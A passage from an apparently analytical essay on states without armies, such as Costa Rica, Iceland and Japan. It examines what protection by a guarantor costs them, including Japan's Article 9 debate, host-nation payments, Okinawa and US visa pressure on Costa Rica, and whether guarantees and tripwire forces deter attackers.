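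Japan's rule that it will not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons has held up better. In an August poll reported in Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*, 76 per cent wanted to keep the rule. The JIP has called for nuclear-powered submarines, but Takaichi's government says the rule still stands.

Supporters of revision argue that a constitution should describe the country as it is. Gaens reports their view that the gap between the text and the actual military weakens respect for law, and that civilian control is harder to define when the constitution does not mention the forces to be controlled. Takaichi adds that members of the SDF deserve recognition. At an upper-house commission on 4 November, the LDP's Tsuneo Kitamura called it "extremely abnormal" that the public had never had a chance to vote on the question, according to *Japan's ruling LDP push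 to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

At the same meeting, Taku Yamazoe of the Communist Party replied that revision was not a priority for the Japanese people. The day before, about 14,000 people had demonstrated outside the Diet on the constitution's eightieth anniversary, a small crowd compared with those of 1960. In the June poll, the most common reason people gave for leaving the constitution unchanged was that its pacifism keeps Japan from becoming a military power. Some of Takaichi's allies have a more practical worry. A senior official told the Washington Examiner that revising Article 9 would open a "Pandora's box" of other demands, including fairer representation for cities, which would make the LDP lose rural seats.

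Opposition in the Diet has nevertheless softened. The Constitutional Democratic Party used to call for repealing the parts of the 2015 laws it considered unconstitutional. It has now joined Komeito to form the Centrist Reform Alliance, which accepts the use of the SDF when Japan's survival is at stake. The alliance's new leader, Junya Ogawa, said in February that writing the SDF into Article 9 was "not unthinkable", according to a critical article in Japan Press Weekly, *Former CDPJ accepts Article 9 amendment and promotes nuclear power* (2026).

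The supporters are right that the text no longer describes the country. But an amendment that only named the SDF would add little to Japan's defences, since the forces, missiles and spending already exist. The two drafts differ more in how they would affect a prime minister's ability to refuse requests to send forces. The LDP's version would keep the ban on war potential, so Takaichi could still have given Trump the same answer in March. Under the JIP's version, she would have had to tell him that Japan was free to send ships but did not want to.

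## What protection costs the protected state

A protected state saves money by having no army, or a small one. It may offset some of this saving by giving its guarantor cash or land, or by accepting policies it would otherwise have refused. The savings, the contributions of cash or land, and the policy concessions are best counted separately, because a country can gain a lot on one and lose on another. Costa Rica has the best-documented savings, Japan pays by far the most towards its guarantor's troops, and Iceland made money from its guarantor's base for much of the Cold War.

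### Costa Rica's growth after 1949

Abarca and Ramírez-Varas tried to measure what Costa Rica gained by giving up its army. Nobody can observe a Costa Rica that kept its army, so they used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in from a weighted average of other countries. They had figures for 1920 to 2010 on fourteen Latin American countries that kept their armies: Mexico, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Argentina.

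The method builds a stand-in for Costa Rica from a weighted average of these countries, matching it as closely as possible to Costa Rica before 1950 on predictors such as school enrolment, cars and telephones per person, land area, foreign investment and farming's share of the economy. For each predictor, it squares the gap between Costa Rica's value and the weighted average, then multiplies the result by a number reflecting how much that predictor matters. The country weights used are those that make the total as small as possible. No weight may be negative and they must add up to one, which keeps the stand-in within the range of real countries. Other Central American countries received more than 80 per cent of the weight, with Honduras receiving the most, and Chile and Uruguay made up the rest.

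Between 1950 and 2010, Costa Rica's income per head grew by 2.28 per cent a year, compared with an estimated 1.46 per cent had it kept its army. Over sixty years, the first rate multiplies income about 3.9 times and the second about 2.4 times, so by 2010 income per head was roughly 60 per cent higher than the estimate.

The result held up under several checks. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas ran the same procedure on the comparison countries, as if each had abolished its army, and found no other sustained gap like Costa Rica's. They moved the supposed date of abolition back to 1945, and the gap still opened only after 1950. They also dropped the countries that made up the stand-in one at a time, and built the stand-in in four other ways. Depending on the method, the gain was between 0.51 and 0.89 percentage points a year, which would make Costa Ricans between 35 and 69 per cent richer by 2010. A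 preliminary version of the study from 2017, which used 1951 as the starting date, found a larger gain of just over one point.

Something probably happened in Costa Rica around 1950 that did not happen elsewhere in the region, but it is much harder to know what. Within a few years of the army's abolition, the civil war ended, the country adopted a new constitution that limited the president's power, and the state began to spend heavily on schools, health and infrastructure. The method measures the combined effect of abolition and these other changes. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas accept this, but argue that abolition was the catalyst because it freed money for the spending and left nobody able to reverse the reforms by force.

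Budget figures suggest that the money Costa Rica saved by abolishing its army paid for only a small part of its later growth in spending on infrastructure, health and education. Public security took about 10 per cent of government spending in the 1940s, and government spending was about 9 per cent of GDP in 1950, so the army and police together cost around 1 per cent of GDP. Spending on infrastructure, health and education rose by almost eleven points, from 2.6 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 13.4 per cent in 1974. Even if Costa Rica had stopped paying for security altogether, which it did not, the savings would have covered less than a tenth of that increase. Most of the money came from growth in total government spending. An army might also have grown, as armies elsewhere in the region did, in which case the true saving was larger than the 1940s budgets imply.

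The argument about coups is stronger, but it depends on comparing Costa Rica with its neighbours. Guatemala, El Salvador and Nicaragua all had civil wars in the second half of the century, so a stand-in for Costa Rica made mostly of Central American countries reflects the damage from those wars. Dropping one country at a time does not fix this, because several of them have the same problem. In the study's favour, Costa Rica was already growing by 2.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970, before the worst of the wars. But Mexico is a reason for caution, because it kept its army and its growth per head still rose by 1.2 points after 1949, more than Costa Rica's did.

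The Rio Treaty's guarantee can explain very little of the gap, because the fourteen comparison countries had it too and kept their armies. At most, the treaty allowed Costa Rica to survive without an army. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas believe it did, because they think Costa Rica could not have driven off the invasions from Nicaragua without it.

### Did a small defence budget make Japan rich?

Japan saved much more in absolute terms, and Yoshida's policy was meant to direct the savings into trade and industry. From the mid-1950s to 1973, Japan's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year while the country invested about 30 per cent of its output, or a little over three points of investment for each point of growth. By a rough calculation using that ratio, if Japan had spent 4 per cent of output on defence instead of 1 per cent and had taken all the extra from investment, growth would have been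 about 0.9 points lower. Over eighteen years, the economy would have grown about 4.1-fold instead of 4.7-fold, leaving it some 14 per cent smaller.

That would have been a serious loss, but Japan would still have had an economic miracle. The calculation also probably overstates the loss, because some of the money would have come out of consumption rather than investment, and growth came from better skills and imported technology as well as new factories. South Korea and Taiwan spent a far larger share of their income on their armed forces and grew almost as fast. Japan still spent about 1 per cent through the 1990s, when its economy hardly grew. Low defence spending probably helped, but the popular idea that Japan got rich because the Americans paid for its defence exaggerates the effect.

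### Why a small ally may contribute nothing

American politicians have complained for decades that allies free ride, meaning that they benefit from a shared defence while paying less than a proportionate share. The economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* why this happens even when nobody is behaving badly. An alliance that deters a common enemy produces a public good, because every member benefits whether or not it paid, and protecting one more member costs the others little. Each ally pays the full cost of any forces it adds but receives only part of the benefit.

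They illustrate the argument with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To add some numbers, suppose a unit of defence costs $4 million. When there are already D units, one more is worth $40 million divided by D to Big Atlantis, and $12 million divided by D to Little Atlantis, which has less to protect. On its own, each country keeps buying until another unit is worth no more than it costs, so Big Atlantis stops at 10 units and Little Atlantis at 3.

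Now the two form an alliance, and every unit protects both. If they kept their old forces, they would have 13 units, and another would be worth about $3.1 million to Big Atlantis and $0.9 million to Little Atlantis. A unit costs $4 million, so both make cuts. Big Atlantis stops cutting once the total has fallen to 10. At that point a unit is still worth only $1.2 million to Little Atlantis, so it goes on cutting, and Big Atlantis replaces whatever it removes. Big Atlantis ends up paying for all 10 units, and Little Atlantis gets over three times the defence it had alone for nothing.

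The alliance as a whole also ends up with too little defence. The best total for the two countries jointly is 13 units, because at that point another unit would be worth exactly its $4 million price to them combined. But neither country has a reason to pay for the last three units by itself.

Complete free riding depends on simplifying assumptions. In particular, the example ignores that a country with money to spare usually wants more of everything, including defence. If it included this, Little Atlantis might contribute something, but still less than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser also allow for exceptions. In an all-out war, countries may put every spare resource into defence, as Britain did when it kept up its war effort while American help increased. An ally will also pay for forces that serve its own purposes.

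"An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) tested whether larger NATO members spent a larger share of their income on defence, using the 1964 budgets of fourteen members. They tended to, with the United States spending 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The correlation between the rankings by economic size and by share spent was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match, so size explained only part of the pattern. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, ranked second in share spent, at 7.7 per cent, because it was fighting to keep Angola. The calculation excluded Iceland, which ranked last in both size and share spent and would have strengthened the correlation.

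Iceland is close to a pure Little Atlantis, a small ally protected by forces that a larger one needs anyway. The United States wanted to track Soviet submarines for its own sake, and a few hundred Icelandic soldiers would have added almost nothing. Costa Rica fits less well. Its most likely attacker was Nicaragua, which did not threaten the United States, so the United States had to decide separately to help. Japan fits worst, since the theory expects a large economy to spend heavily on defence. In the mid-1960s Japan spent little more than 1 per cent of its national output, less than Luxembourg, more because of Article 9 of its constitution and its voters than because of its size.

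The guarantor is also in a weak position to complain. Treaties rarely fix how much each member must spend, and once the large ally has signed, it has given up its best threat, which was to leave the small ally undefended. Carrying out that threat would hurt the large ally more than the small one, because it values the shared defence more highly. It would also gain little by winning the argument, since in the example above Big Atlantis could get at most three units from its partner. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that lecturing small allies about fairness was pointless, because they were acting in their own interest.

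Splitting specific bills did get small allies to contribute. NATO shared the cost of pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, and smaller members paid a larger share of their income towards these projects than the big ones did. A small ally can also contribute by giving way on policy. A guarantor that can't get soldiers from its ally therefore has good reason to ask for a contribution to its bases, for land, or for political support.

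### Japan's bill for American troops

Under Article 24 of the 1960 Status of Forces Agreement, which sets out the legal position of American forces in Japan, the United States pays to maintain its troops and Japan provides the land. In 1978 Japan voluntarily began to pay for more than this, according to a critical account in Japan Press Weekly. The payments now cover benefits for Japanese workers on the bases; housing, schools and recreation for American families; and the cost of moving some training elsewhere. Japanese critics call this the "sympathy budget".

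Japan and the United States set Japan's contribution to the cost of hosting American troops for five years at a time. The current agreement, signed in January 2022, provides 1,055.1 billion yen up to March 2027, or about 210 billion a year. For the next five years the United States wants more than 3 trillion yen, according to Japan Today's *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs*. Japan is considering about 1.5 trillion, which would exceed the record of 1.35 trillion from the late 1990s. Some of the money would go towards moving base functions underground and strengthening buildings against explosions and electromagnetic attack.

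The Japanese figure overstates how much more support the United States would receive. A source quoted in the Jiji Press report *U.S. Seen Demanding Tripling of Japan's Host Nation Support* (2026) said that exchange rates alone would raise the bill in yen to about one and a half times its previous level. That increase would give the United States roughly what it gets now.

President Trump has wanted Japan to pay more for hosting US forces for years. During his first term he is believed to have asked it to quadruple its payments, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Begin Working-Level Talks on Host Nation Support* (2026). He reportedly raised the subject again during tariff negotiations in April 2025. Gen Nakatani, then Japan's defence minister, answered that the two sides had a deal until 2027 and that there was no reason to change it, according to The Japan Times (2025). The five-year agreements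 give Japan some protection, because the United States can renegotiate the price only when one expires.

Japan's current agreement on payments for American troops is about to expire. Both governments want a new one by the end of 2026, but *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministers' Meeting to Be Postponed* (2026), a Jiji report, states that at the start of December the United States was still demanding triple the payments, and Japan expected a visit by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to be postponed. The report also mentions that the Trump administration wants allies to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence. Japan's economy produces over 600 trillion yen a year, so going from 2 to 3.5 per cent would cost it at least 9 trillion yen a year. Tripling the payments for American troops would add about 0.4 trillion, less than a twentieth as much.

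In a trade agreement of July 2025, Japan promised to fund $550 billion of investment in American industries before 2029, under a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary. In return it got a general tariff of 15 per cent instead of the 25 Trump had proposed. Japan's reliance on American troops probably weakened its negotiating position. But Switzerland, which is neutral and has no American guarantee, promised $200 billion later that year to lower its own tariffs, which suggests that both countries were mainly paying for access to the American market rather than for protection.

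### Okinawa

Japan can share the financial cost of hosting American forces across the country more easily than the land they use, which is mostly in Okinawa, a chain of islands in the far south. Okinawa has less than 1 per cent of Japan's territory. It has about 70 per cent of the facilities and areas that American forces use in Japan, and roughly half of the 55,000 troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Japan Relations* (2026). If the 70 per cent is a fair guide to land, the share of land taken up by American bases is over two hundred times as high in Okinawa as in the rest of the country.

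The American military presence in Okinawa is partly a legacy of American rule, which lasted until 1972. The longest dispute is over Futenma, a Marine air station in the middle of a crowded city. The Japanese and American governments want to move it to a quieter part of the main island, while many Okinawans want it out of the prefecture altogether. In a 2019 prefectural referendum, about 72 per cent of voters opposed construction for the new site, but the Japanese government continued building. A plan to move some 4,000 Marines to Guam has gone slowly, and 210 were there in March 2026.

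Crimes by American personnel cause the most anger. On 3 October 2026 a 39-year-old woman was found dead in a hotel in Naha, Okinawa's capital. The next day police arrested a 20-year-old Marine from the Futenma base on suspicion of murder, which he denies. Xinhua's *Takaichi says Japan, U.S. in talks on tightening rules* (2026) links the arguments about sovereignty that follow such cases to the rules on custody. Japan normally has the first right to try American personnel for off-duty crimes. But if the suspect is already in American hands, the Americans can in principle keep him until Japanese prosecutors bring charges, so a suspect who gets back to base is harder to question. Prime Minister Takaichi's government opened talks with Washington on preventing further crimes but did not propose changing the agreement that sets these rules.

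Other prefectures besides Okinawa also want the pact governing U.S. forces changed. People's Daily Online's *15 Japanese prefectures jointly call for revising pact governing U.S. forces* (2026) reports that the governors of fifteen prefectures with American bases asked Tokyo to revise it in August 2026. They want Japanese law to restrict military flights and leaks of hazardous substances. Both of these reports come from Chinese state media, which have good reason to emphasize friction between the allies, but the complaints are real, and Okinawa's governors have been making them for decades.

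### Paying instead of fighting

The Gulf War of 1991 is the clearest case of Japan paying for its restraint. The United States wanted help driving Iraq out of Kuwait, but Japan had no law that would let it send troops, and its government failed to get one through the Diet in time. Japan instead gave about $13 billion, more than $100 per person, and raised taxes to cover part of it. Kuwait later took out advertisements in American newspapers thanking the countries that had helped, but did not include Japan.

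Japanese politicians took this as a humiliation, and those who wanted to send troops abroad have cited it ever since. Paying was not obviously a bad deal for Japan, which lost no soldiers and depended on Gulf oil at least as much as the countries that fought, but it did not earn Japan gratitude. Germany, where most politicians then believed that the constitution ruled out sending combat troops, also paid billions and received much the same criticism.

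### Iceland's income from the base

Iceland earned money from its protector. The United States paid no rent for the Keflavík base, but it hired Icelanders, bought local services and paid for a lot of construction. In the mid-1950s the base probably brought in close to a fifth of the country's foreign-currency earnings. Iceland also received more Marshall aid per head than any other country, although the war had left it richer than before. The base mattered less as the economy grew, and when US forces left in 2006, the main economic loss was several hundred jobs in the surrounding towns.

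Japan and Iceland both gave the Americans land, but only Japan also sends money. Part of the reason must be that Iceland was poor when the arrangement began, while Japan was a rich exporter when it started its voluntary payments in 1978, and Americans resented its large trade surplus. Iceland could also plausibly threaten to close the base, and had come close to doing so during the Cod Wars, while no Japanese government since 1960 has made such a threat.

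Iceland has recently begun to pay more. It gives about 4 billion krónur a year, or almost 28 million euros, to the Czech-led fund that buys weapons for Ukraine, according to Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir. That is about 70 euros per Icelander. In 2025 the NATO allies agreed to aim to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on armed forces and up to 1.5 per cent on related areas such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. Iceland's own goal of 1.5 per cent by 2035 in effect accepts the second target but not the first. An ally with no soldiers needs some arrangement of this kind, and the other allies have so far accepted Iceland's.

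### The Iraq list

In March 2003 the White House published a list of countries that supported the invasion of Iraq. It included Japan and six states without armies: Costa Rica, Iceland, Panama, Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. This looks like good evidence that protected states have to endorse their guarantor's wars.

Costa Rica's support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq is weaker evidence than it looks that relying on American protection limits a state's foreign policy. Most of the nearly fifty countries on Washington's list of supporters had armies, while Dominica and Grenada, which have none, stayed off it. Canada and Mexico also refused to join, although they depend on the United States for most of their trade. Central American governments had a separate reason to please Washington that spring, because they had just begun negotiating a free-trade agreement with it. El Salvador,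 Honduras and Nicaragua later sent soldiers to Iraq, but Costa Rica had none to send and offered only a statement of support.

Several Costa Ricans, including the law student Luis Roberto Zamora, challenged their government's support for the invasion of Iraq in the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court. In September 2004 the chamber ruled that this support was incompatible with the constitution's commitment to peace, the country's neutrality and the United Nations system. It annulled the decision and told the government to have Costa Rica taken off the list of coalition members, which the government then asked Washington to do. Costa Rica had given up little by backing the invasion. It was not visibly punished for withdrawing its support and seems to have lost little by doing so.

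Iceland and Japan found it harder to back out of supporting the US-led war in Iraq. Two Icelandic ministers, Davíð Oddsson and Halldór Ásgrímsson, had committed their country without consulting the Althing's foreign affairs committee, and the decision remained a grievance for years. Japan sent about 600 ground troops to do reconstruction work. In 2008 the Nagoya High Court found that Japanese flights carrying other countries' soldiers into Baghdad violated Article 9 of Japan's constitution. But it rejected the plaintiffs' claims, so the finding was not binding, and the government continued the flights until the end of the year.

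### The visa cases

In 2025, American pressure on Costa Rica targeted individual politicians. President Rodrigo Chaves had excluded Chinese companies such as Huawei from the country's 5G mobile network, as the United States wanted, and opposition politicians objected. In February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited San José and offered to help "punish" officials who supported the Chinese firms, according to The Tico Times (2025). Three members of the Legislative Assembly who had opposed the exclusion then lost their American visas, as did another opposition politician.

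On 1 April the United States also revoked the visa of Óscar Arias, the former president who had defied Washington over the contras. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the embassy's email cited only a section of immigration law and unspecified new information. Arias went to the embassy to ask why. In an interview with Fadel and Manuel (2025), he said that staff there blamed his close ties with China, with which he had established diplomatic relations in 2007. He suspected that his comments about Trump had also counted against him. DW reports that shortly before Rubio's visit, Arias had compared Trump to a Roman emperor and written that Washington had never given his governments orders as if Costa Rica were a "Banana Republic". The State Department replied that visa records are confidential.

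More visa revocations became public in July, including those of Arias's brother Rodrigo, who was president of the Legislative Assembly, and two judges of the constitutional chamber, which had struck down support for the Iraq war. Vanessa Castro, the Assembly's vice president, told her colleagues that the embassy had accused her of contacts with the Chinese Communist Party. She denied it and pointed out that she had supported free trade with the United States and joint patrols against drug traffickers. AP's *Costa Rican lawmaker says the US revoked her visa over alleged ties* adds that media friendly to Chaves came to ask about her visa before she knew she had lost it. Q Costa Rica also lists an auditor at the state electricity company among those who lost visas.

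That September, the State Department gave a general reason in *Visa Restrictions on Central American Nationals Working with the CCP* (Rubio, 2025), which announced restrictions on Central Americans who intentionally act for the Chinese Communist Party and undermine the rule of law, and on their immediate families. Such conduct could include bribery or espionage, but no public evidence connects the Costa Rican politicians with anything of the sort. The verifiable link among several of them is that they had opposed Chaves or the 5G decision. In May 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *US revokes visas for prominent Costa Rican newspaper directors in apparent retaliation* (2026) that five of the seven directors of La Nación, a newspaper Chaves had often attacked, had also lost their visas.

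Costa Rica's government had already given the United States what it wanted on 5G, and the loss of visas penalized people in the country who opposed that decision. Losing a visa is minor compared with losing a security guarantee, and nobody suggested that the United States would stop defending Costa Rica. But the penalty falls on individuals, including judges who may have to rule on American interests again.

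### Lacking an army or being small

Politicians and officials in countries with armies have lost their visas too, which suggests that Costa Rica's vulnerability to this pressure did not come from lacking an army. In 2025 the United States also revoked the visas of Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, and of Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court. Colombia has fought guerrillas for decades with a large army, and Brazil has the biggest armed forces in Latin America. Costa Rican politicians were vulnerable because they travel to the United States and some have children or business there, and a small army would not have changed that.

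A country that wants foreign troops to stay can be pressed to pay for them even if it has an army of its own. South Korea has one of the largest armies in the world and still contributes to the cost of the American troops based there. In 2019 Trump asked it for about five times what it was paying.

Most of the concessions that resulted from having no army came at the start, in 1951, when Iceland let in foreign troops in peacetime and Japan granted bases without getting a guarantee in return. A country that cannot defend itself and is still seeking a guarantee has very little to bargain with. Both countries later got better terms, Japan by rearming and Iceland by making use of its location.

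Having an army brings burdens beyond its budget, because guarantors ask allies with armies to send soldiers. South Korea sent hundreds of thousands of men to Vietnam, and Central American armies went to Iraq. Japan had no soldiers it could send to the Gulf War in 1991, so it paid $13 billion instead. Many governments would have been glad to pay money rather than send troops.

Okinawa's burden is the hardest to explain in this way. Japan is not a small state and now has armed forces, and it could press for the bases to be spread more evenly without giving up the alliance. But Okinawans make up only about 1 per cent of the population, and few other prefectures have volunteered to take the Marines.

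## Why a guarantor keeps or breaks its promise

A guarantor makes its promise in peacetime, when doing so requires little sacrifice. If someone attacks the protected state anyway, the guarantor has to decide again whether to fight, and it may now lose more by fighting than the protected state is worth to it. A potential attacker can foresee this, so a promise to fight for another state is hard to make believable.

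In the 1950s Americans worried a great deal about whether their promises to defend allies were credible. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had negotiated Japan's first security treaty, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Carrying out the threat would have been suicidal against an enemy that could respond with its own nuclear weapons. The political scientist Dan Reiter describes two further reasons for doubt in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025): no world government could make the United States keep its word, and officials feared that American voters would refuse to pay for another war.

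### How likely a response has to be

Suppose an attacker gains G if the guarantor stays out and loses L if the guarantor responds. If the attacker puts the chance of a response at p, its expected gain from attacking is (1 − p) × G − p × L. This is less than zero, the value of doing nothing, when p is greater than G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the attacker has a four-in-five chance of gaining 10 and a one-in-five chance of losing 40, so its expected gain is zero. If it thinks the chance is 30 per cent, it expects to lose 5 and does not attack.

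A guarantor's promise can deter attackers and keep a protected state fairly safe even if the guarantor would probably not come to its defense, as long as a response would hurt the attacker much more than a successful attack would help it.

The model assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting. If the attacker's position is getting worse and waiting would lose it 10, the threshold becomes (10 + 10)/50, or 40 per cent. The model also treats L as fixed, but an attacker that can seize its target and dig in before help arrives would lose less. If L falls to 10, that change alone raises the threshold to 50 per cent. Also, p is only the attacker's estimate, which may be badly wrong.

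Raising L can also lower p. For example, threatening nuclear war makes L enormous but lowers p, because the guarantor would suffer too.

Similarly, the guarantor has reason to fight if the value of saving the protected state, plus the penalty for breaking its promise, exceeds what it would lose by going to war. If saving the protected state is worth 15 to it and it would lose 30 in the war, the penalty has to be more than 15. A guarantor can try to raise that penalty in advance, and much of the research on alliances is about whether this works.

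### What the protected state is worth

A guarantor is most likely to fight for a country it would have wanted to defend anyway. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war* (Tomz, Weeks and Bansak, 2023) tested this on about 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The voters read about an imaginary Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden. Some read that the victim was a NATO member and others that it was not, although none of the four belonged to NATO at the time.

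When the attacked country was outside NATO, 53 to 55 per cent of respondents supported using force to defend Finland or Sweden, but only 36 to 38 per cent supported it for Bosnia or Georgia. NATO membership raised support by 32 or 33 points for Bosnia and Georgia, and by less for Finland and Sweden. Across all four countries, it raised support from 45 to 74 per cent.

Tomz and colleagues use these figures to distinguish an alliance's reliability, which is how likely a country is to defend its ally, from its consequence, which is how much the promise adds to that likelihood. In their experiment, NATO membership was more reliable for Finland and Sweden but had a larger effect for Bosnia and Georgia.

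Iceland during the Cold War resembles Finland in this respect. Soviet submarines passed its coast, so the United States would very probably have fought for Keflavík without any treaty. The promise was therefore reliable but may not have added much. Costa Rica was not on a Soviet submarine route, so its treaty probably mattered more, but the country had less reason to be sure it would be honored.

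A protected state cannot control how much its guarantor values it, and that value can fall quickly, as the American withdrawal from Keflavík, Iceland, showed in 2006.

### Reputation, voters and the wording of treaties

A promise also gives the guarantor reasons to fight that are unrelated to the territory. In *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (2021), Tomz and Weeks report experiments in which an alliance greatly increased Americans' willingness to intervene. People worried that standing aside would damage their country's reputation and felt a moral duty to an ally. The alliance made the biggest difference when the war would be costly, the stakes were low and the victim was not a democracy. This is encouraging for small protected states, since defending them often looks like a costly war with low stakes.

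How much an alliance raises support for intervention depends on who the guarantor is. *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf in six countries. An alliance with the victim raised support most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil.

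Survey respondents do not bear the consequences of their answers, however, and voters do not decide alone. *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance* (Reiter and Greenhill, 2024) reports two experiments on what happens when leaders try to avoid a treaty commitment. Support for intervention fell significantly when Americans read that the president and the opposition agreed that the treaty did not legally require sending troops. This legal argument reduced support more than telling people that the war was not in the national interest.

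Loose treaty wording allows that argument. NATO members must take only the action each "deems necessary", and the US treaty with Japan lets each party act under its own constitution. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has similar flexibility and that, given this flexibility, none has clearly been violated. This record overstates the guarantors' reliability, because treaties that leave so much to their judgment are hard to violate.

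The same wording also leaves them free to fight. President Lyndon Johnson believed in 1964 that the Manila Pact, an alliance, committed the United States to defending South Vietnam. Reiter considers this an exception and notes that Johnson and other presidents often used the pact's flexibility to stay out of other conflicts.

The kind of response people expect also matters. In a survey reported in 38 North's *Public Perceptions About What the US Would Do if North Korea Invaded South Korea* (2025), nearly a quarter of Americans thought the United States would do nothing. South Koreans were more confident that it would at least send weapons and intelligence. South Korea has a large army that could use them, but they would be much less useful to a country with no soldiers.

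### Troops who can die

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a more drastic way to raise the penalty for staying out. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he considered the Western garrison in West Berlin, a city surrounded by communist East Germany. Its roughly 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have held off the Soviet army. But Schelling wrote that "they can die", which would make it harder for their governments to stay out of the war.

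He thought their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to stop there, because its reputation would be at stake and an angry public would demand a response. The Soviet Union could foresee this and would leave the city alone. A tripwire force like this deters by raising p, even though it is too small to change the outcome of the first battle.

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably create a demand for war. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. These men were not guarding an ally against invasion, so the comparison with Berlin is loose, but the cases do show that governments can take casualties without escalating.

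Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward looked for the effect in public opinion. In an experiment they described in Good Authority (2018), a political science website, they showed each of 1,200 people recruited online five pairs of imaginary invasions. They varied fifteen features of the scenarios at random to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in support |
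|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the country | No troops | +3 points |
| A few thousand US troops | No troops | +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the US | No treaty | +5 points |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 points |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 points |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 points |
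| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 points |

A few thousand troops had the same effect as tens of thousands, as Schelling would have expected, but the effect was small. The prospect of heavy losses had an effect more than five times as large.

The 5 points for a treaty are far fewer than the 29 points that Tomz and colleagues found for NATO membership. People weighing fifteen features at once probably give each one less thought, and in 2022 NATO was constantly in the news. Neither figure is a good guide to the Rio Treaty, which few American voters could name.

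In the 2018 scenarios, the troops were present in the country but had not been attacked. Musgrave and Ward added attacks in two later experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and people seemed to want revenge more than they worried about reputation. Reiter and Poast cite another experiment that also points to a real effect, in which Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had already died.

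### Berlin and Korea

Berlin was Schelling's best example. But Reiter and Poast report that, according to archives opened since he wrote, neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no invasion to deter. By 1961, Soviet and East German leaders were mostly trying to stop people from leaving East Germany, so they closed the border. The archives are good evidence against a planned invasion, but Soviet leaders may never have considered one because they took an American response for granted.

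Korea provides a better test because the number of American troops changed. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950, after Kim assured him that the invasion would be over within days, Stalin approved it and insisted that the Americans must not have time "to come to their senses".

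This was a plan for a fait accompli, a conquest completed before help can arrive. In the model's terms, Stalin was counting on a low L as well as a low p. Reiter and Poast conclude that a guarantor's troops deter an attack when there are enough of them to slow or defeat it, and that a few hundred who can do neither are not enough.

Between Stalin's two answers, troop numbers changed, but the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and the communists won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. The United States had no defence treaty with South Korea in 1950, yet it entered the war within days. The small force therefore failed to deter an attack that the guarantor went on to resist, which is little comfort to a state that relies on deterrence because it has no army.

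Their third case, Belgium in 1914, is more speculative. They argue that a large British force stationed there before the war would have deterred Germany, whose plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be "very difficult" if the English army was present. Britain had sent no troops, so the case is not evidence of how a small force would have fared. Belgium's neutrality also made any foreign garrison politically difficult.

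Some researchers still defend tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it hard for the guarantor to stay out of a war, because nationalism makes the soldiers' deaths hard to ignore. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) uses data since the Second World War and finds that deterrence works better when more of America's military capability is on an ally's soil, and fails more often when more of it is nearby but outside the ally's territory. This supports stationing troops with allies but does not settle how many are needed. The United States may also station troops where it already cares most, which could explain part of the finding.

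Reiter adds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not try to tie their hands by sending small forces to Europe. He thinks leaders avoid such commitments because they dread being dragged into the wrong war. They would rather pay in advance, for example by building up forces, and stay free to keep out of a war. For a protected state, though, the effect matters more than the motive, and troops can be hard to withdraw whatever the reason for sending them. *What's in a Tripwire* (Work 2022) finds that American presidents repeatedly tried to reduce or withdraw the forces in South Korea and ran into delays each time.

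A guarantor could in theory remove all doubt by making its response automatic, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Reiter finds that no state has given a computer the power to start a war, and that even Perimeter, the Soviet system often described as such a machine, did not give a computer that power.

### What this means without an army

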